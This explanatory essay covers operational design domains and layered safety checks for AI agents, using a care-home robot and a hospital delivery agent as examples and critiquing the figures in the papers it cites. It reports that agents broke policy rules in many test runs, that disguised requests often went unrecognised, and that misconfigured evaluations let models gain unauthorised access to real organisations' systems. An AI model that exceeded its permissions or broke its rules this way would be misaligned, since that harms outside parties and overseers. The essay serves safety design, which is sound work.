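- Assets include data, computing power, tools and money.

Assessors work through the categories and record the hazards that arise when the categories interact. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the application is health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is that a program trained on too few images of darker skin may miss skin cancers. Khlaaf lists nine possible roles for human oversight, because "a human in the loop" could mean someone who corrects the system's errors or someone who only takes responsibility for them.

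These categories help people find hazards, but they do not set a boundary that a program can check. "Human health" has no permitted range, and the taxonomy treats tools as assets to protect without specifying which ones the system may use. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) fills some of these gaps. Its six dimensions of autonomy include which actions an agent may take, what it may commit its owner to, and how people can override it.

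Suppose the hospital uses an agent to book its robot's deliveries. An ODD for the agent could look like this, with illustrative values.

| Attribute | Permitted setting | Can a program enforce it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Deliveries of medicines that a doctor has prescribed | Partly; it can check the prescription but not what the user means |
| Users | Nurses and pharmacists on duty | Yes, from logins and the rota |
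| Tools | Read orders; book or cancel a delivery | Yes |
| Data | Orders for the user's own ward | Yes |
| Network access | The hospital's delivery server only | Yes, with a firewall |
| Human oversight | A pharmacist approves any cancellation of an urgent delivery | Partly; it can require approval but not careful reading |
| Requests | About deliveries, not treatment | No |

### A three-layer design for language-model agents

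In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe three layers of checks, with an ODD check in the middle. Each layer has a contract under which it provides a guarantee with a stated probability if its assumption holds. The next layer takes that guarantee as its assumption.

| Layer | When it checks | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
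|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before any sensor reading | The request comes from an authorised user | The plan includes only authorised places, handles conditional steps correctly and breaks no policy or ethical rule |
| Operational | Once sensors have shown the state of the surroundings | The user layer's guarantee | The system stays within its ODD, and steps outside the ODD do not go ahead |
| Functional | Continuously during movement | The operational layer's guarantee | There are no collisions, contact forces stay within a limit, and any violation leads to a correction or a safe stop |

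The paper's example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check that the residents are well and have had enough to drink, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. A language model turns this request into a plan.

The user layer rejects the plan if it leaves out the water, sends the robot into a room during a rest period, or takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. This layer can also set numerical limits and forbidden zones. Later layers can add to these but not relax them, so the lowest speed limit from any layer applies.

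The operational layer then compares the surroundings with the ODD. A clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, so the layer removes that visit from the plan and notifies the caregiver. The corridor to Room 12 is dim, but the robot can stay within the ODD by moving at a reduced speed. If conditions get worse, the layer can withdraw permission for some tools or actions, require more frequent checkpoints, hand over to a person, or move the robot to a minimal risk condition.

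The functional layer makes the robot wait when a resident enters the corridor, and limits the force of its arm as it hands over the water. In Room 18, rearranged furniture blocks the delivery point. The functional layer reports this to the layers above, which can produce a new plan.

Removing a step can make the remaining steps useless. If the kitchen were closed instead of Room 15, the shortened plan could stay within the ODD but send the robot without water to a thirsty resident. The user layer approved only the original plan, so it should recheck every plan after the operational layer changes it.

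### Has anyone tested the design?

Bensalem and colleagues report no test of the complete design. They calculate its safety with illustrative probabilities, partly based on published results for other systems: 0.95 for the user layer, 0.90 for the operational layer and 0.92 for the functional layer. Without knowing how often the layers fail together, the chance that all three guarantees hold is at least

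0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

The result is better if the user layer filters out plans that would have caused trouble later. Bensalem and colleagues suppose that the operational layer then succeeds with probability 0.94 and the functional layer with probability 0.96. Combined with the user layer's 0.95, this gives an overall probability of success of 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.857. A robot that made ten rounds a day would still break at least one guarantee on about ten rounds a week, although some of these failures would be minor, such as forgetting a glass of water, and would not injure anyone.

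Some of the paper's other figures are wrong or inconsistent. It gives 0.830 as a lower bound that allows for pairs of layers failing together, but its exact formula gives 0.826 with the same inputs. The formula that gives 0.830 is an upper bound. The paper also treats both 0.826 and 0.857 as exact results for the same robot, but 0.826 assumes that any two layers fail together in 2 per cent of runs, which would make the operational layer's success rate on approved plans about 0.92, not 0.94.

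Bensalem and colleagues describe their bounds as a target for certification "rather than deployable certificates". They also claim that an adequate design needs at least three separately certified stages. The timing part of their argument is sound, since no check made before the robot sets out can establish what is happening in Room 15 when it arrives. But they count a single component that makes all three checks in turn as three hidden layers, so the claim is partly true by definition.

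The functional layer is also hard to apply to agents that work only with software, because its guarantees concern collisions and forces, which actions like bank transfers don't involve. Such an agent also can't always stop safely. If the hospital's agent stops after cancelling a delivery but before booking the replacement, the ward gets no medicine.

When an agent controls a machine, its limits can again be set in physical units. The AI company Anthropic has opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for agents that operate laboratory and factory equipment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*, the standard can include limits on a robot arm's speed and angles. Such limits are most dependable if the arm's own controller enforces them, because safety then doesn't depend on the agent following them.

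### Requests have no agreed coordinates

Engineers can measure rain in millimetres an hour, but Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet found a suitable measure of distance for the meanings that language models handle. Comparing words is not enough, because "Cancel the delivery to Ward 6" and "Don't cancel the delivery to Ward 6" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while two requests with no words in common can mean the same thing. Without a measure of distance, engineers cannot say how far a request is from the boundary of an ODD or use the kernel method to draw that boundary from past requests.

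People also disagree about where the boundary should be. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, found two nearly identical questions in a test of sales agents. Both asked whether a potential customer was "qualified" given recent discussions, but to pass, the agent had to refuse one on privacy grounds and answer the other.

Detecting an ODD exit is correspondingly difficult. Bensalem and colleagues cite research in which leading language models failed to recognise about 12 per cent of direct requests outside their permitted subject. When the researchers altered the requests to deceive the models, the figure rose to about 71 per cent. Newer models may do better, but people can deliberately disguise their requests, a problem that does not arise when a gauge measures rain.

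### An agent changes its own conditions, and no model predicts what it will do

Dai and colleagues point out that an autonomous system's actions change what it can do later, the risks it faces and the information it has. A car also affects its surroundings, since other drivers react to it, but it cannot create new roads to drive on. An agent with broad permissions may be able to install software, change settings or open an account, and so leave the conditions that its developers assessed. A check before the task starts would miss this. The checkpoints in the three-layer design partly address the problem by limiting how long an agent can continue between checks of its conditions.

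The delivery robot's engineers can also calculate where it could be when it stops, because physics limits how its speed can change. They would have no comparable equation for predicting the limits of an agent's next action. Khlaaf points out that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns, but not what it learns.

Testing could make up for some of this. Each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones, so testers would have to count whole tasks, as the robot's engineers counted whole stops. As with the stops, 299 independent tasks in which the agent broke no rule would support a failure rate of at most 1 per cent on similar tasks. But users can ask a general-purpose agent for almost anything, so nobody knows whether their requests will resemble the tests. Bensalem and colleagues add that developers have to re-estimate the probabilities whenever they update or replace the language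 model.

### Permissions can be exact

Some conditions are easier to enforce for an AI agent than for a robot. A server can always check whether a user has permission to cancel an order, whereas the delivery robot cannot sense how slippery the floor is.

Hong and colleagues examined the safety and security rules for agents in customer service, in-car assistance and medical records. They judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74 per cent. Nearly all of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the person who wants to cancel it. The share was lowest for medical records, at 34 of 57. A language model had written the medical records rules, so they may not match what a real hospital would require.

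Enforcing a rule in code is more dependable than stating it in the agent's prompt. On the customer-service tests, agents using the language model GPT-5 still broke a rule in 20 per cent of runs, down from 52 per cent with the older GPT-4o. When the group enforced rules in code, the agents completed at least as many tasks as before, possibly because they tried a permitted action after another was blocked.

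The remaining rules covered things such as tone, invented information and common sense. One barred the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce that, but it would refuse compensation to a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

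Exact permissions let engineers limit the harm without predicting the agent's behaviour. They can assume the agent will take the worst permitted action at every step and check whether the result is tolerable. The set of everything the agent can do then serves the same purpose as a robot's reachable set. Suppose the delivery server accepts at most five cancellations an hour from the hospital's agent, and a pharmacist must approve the cancellation of any urgent delivery. However badly the language model behaves, the agent alone can cancel no more than five non-urgent deliveries an hour. A similar limit on bookings would prevent it from filling the robot's schedule.

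This works only if each tool does something narrow. A command line is a single entry in a list of tools, but it lets an agent do almost anything on a computer. Tools can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that can read patients' records and send emails can leak the records, although neither tool could do so alone.

An agent becomes less general-purpose as engineers limit its tools more exactly. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of tests for agent safety and security. None of the 55 sets for general-purpose agents included checkable rules that applied across the agent's tasks, but five of the 25 for specialised agents did. The tests only show what researchers chose to write down, so such rules may still be possible for general-purpose agents. But the results suggest that the method suits an agent with a fixed job, such as booking deliveries, much better than one that can do anything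 its user asks.

Even an exact list of permissions protects people only if the computer system is configured to match it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that misconfigured tests had let the company's models reach the internet and gain unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic and its testing partner had wrongly assumed that the tests were isolated.

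The hospital should therefore test its firewall as well as specify it. Before each shift, a separate program could try to reach an outside address from the agent's computer, and keep the agent switched off if the connection succeeded.
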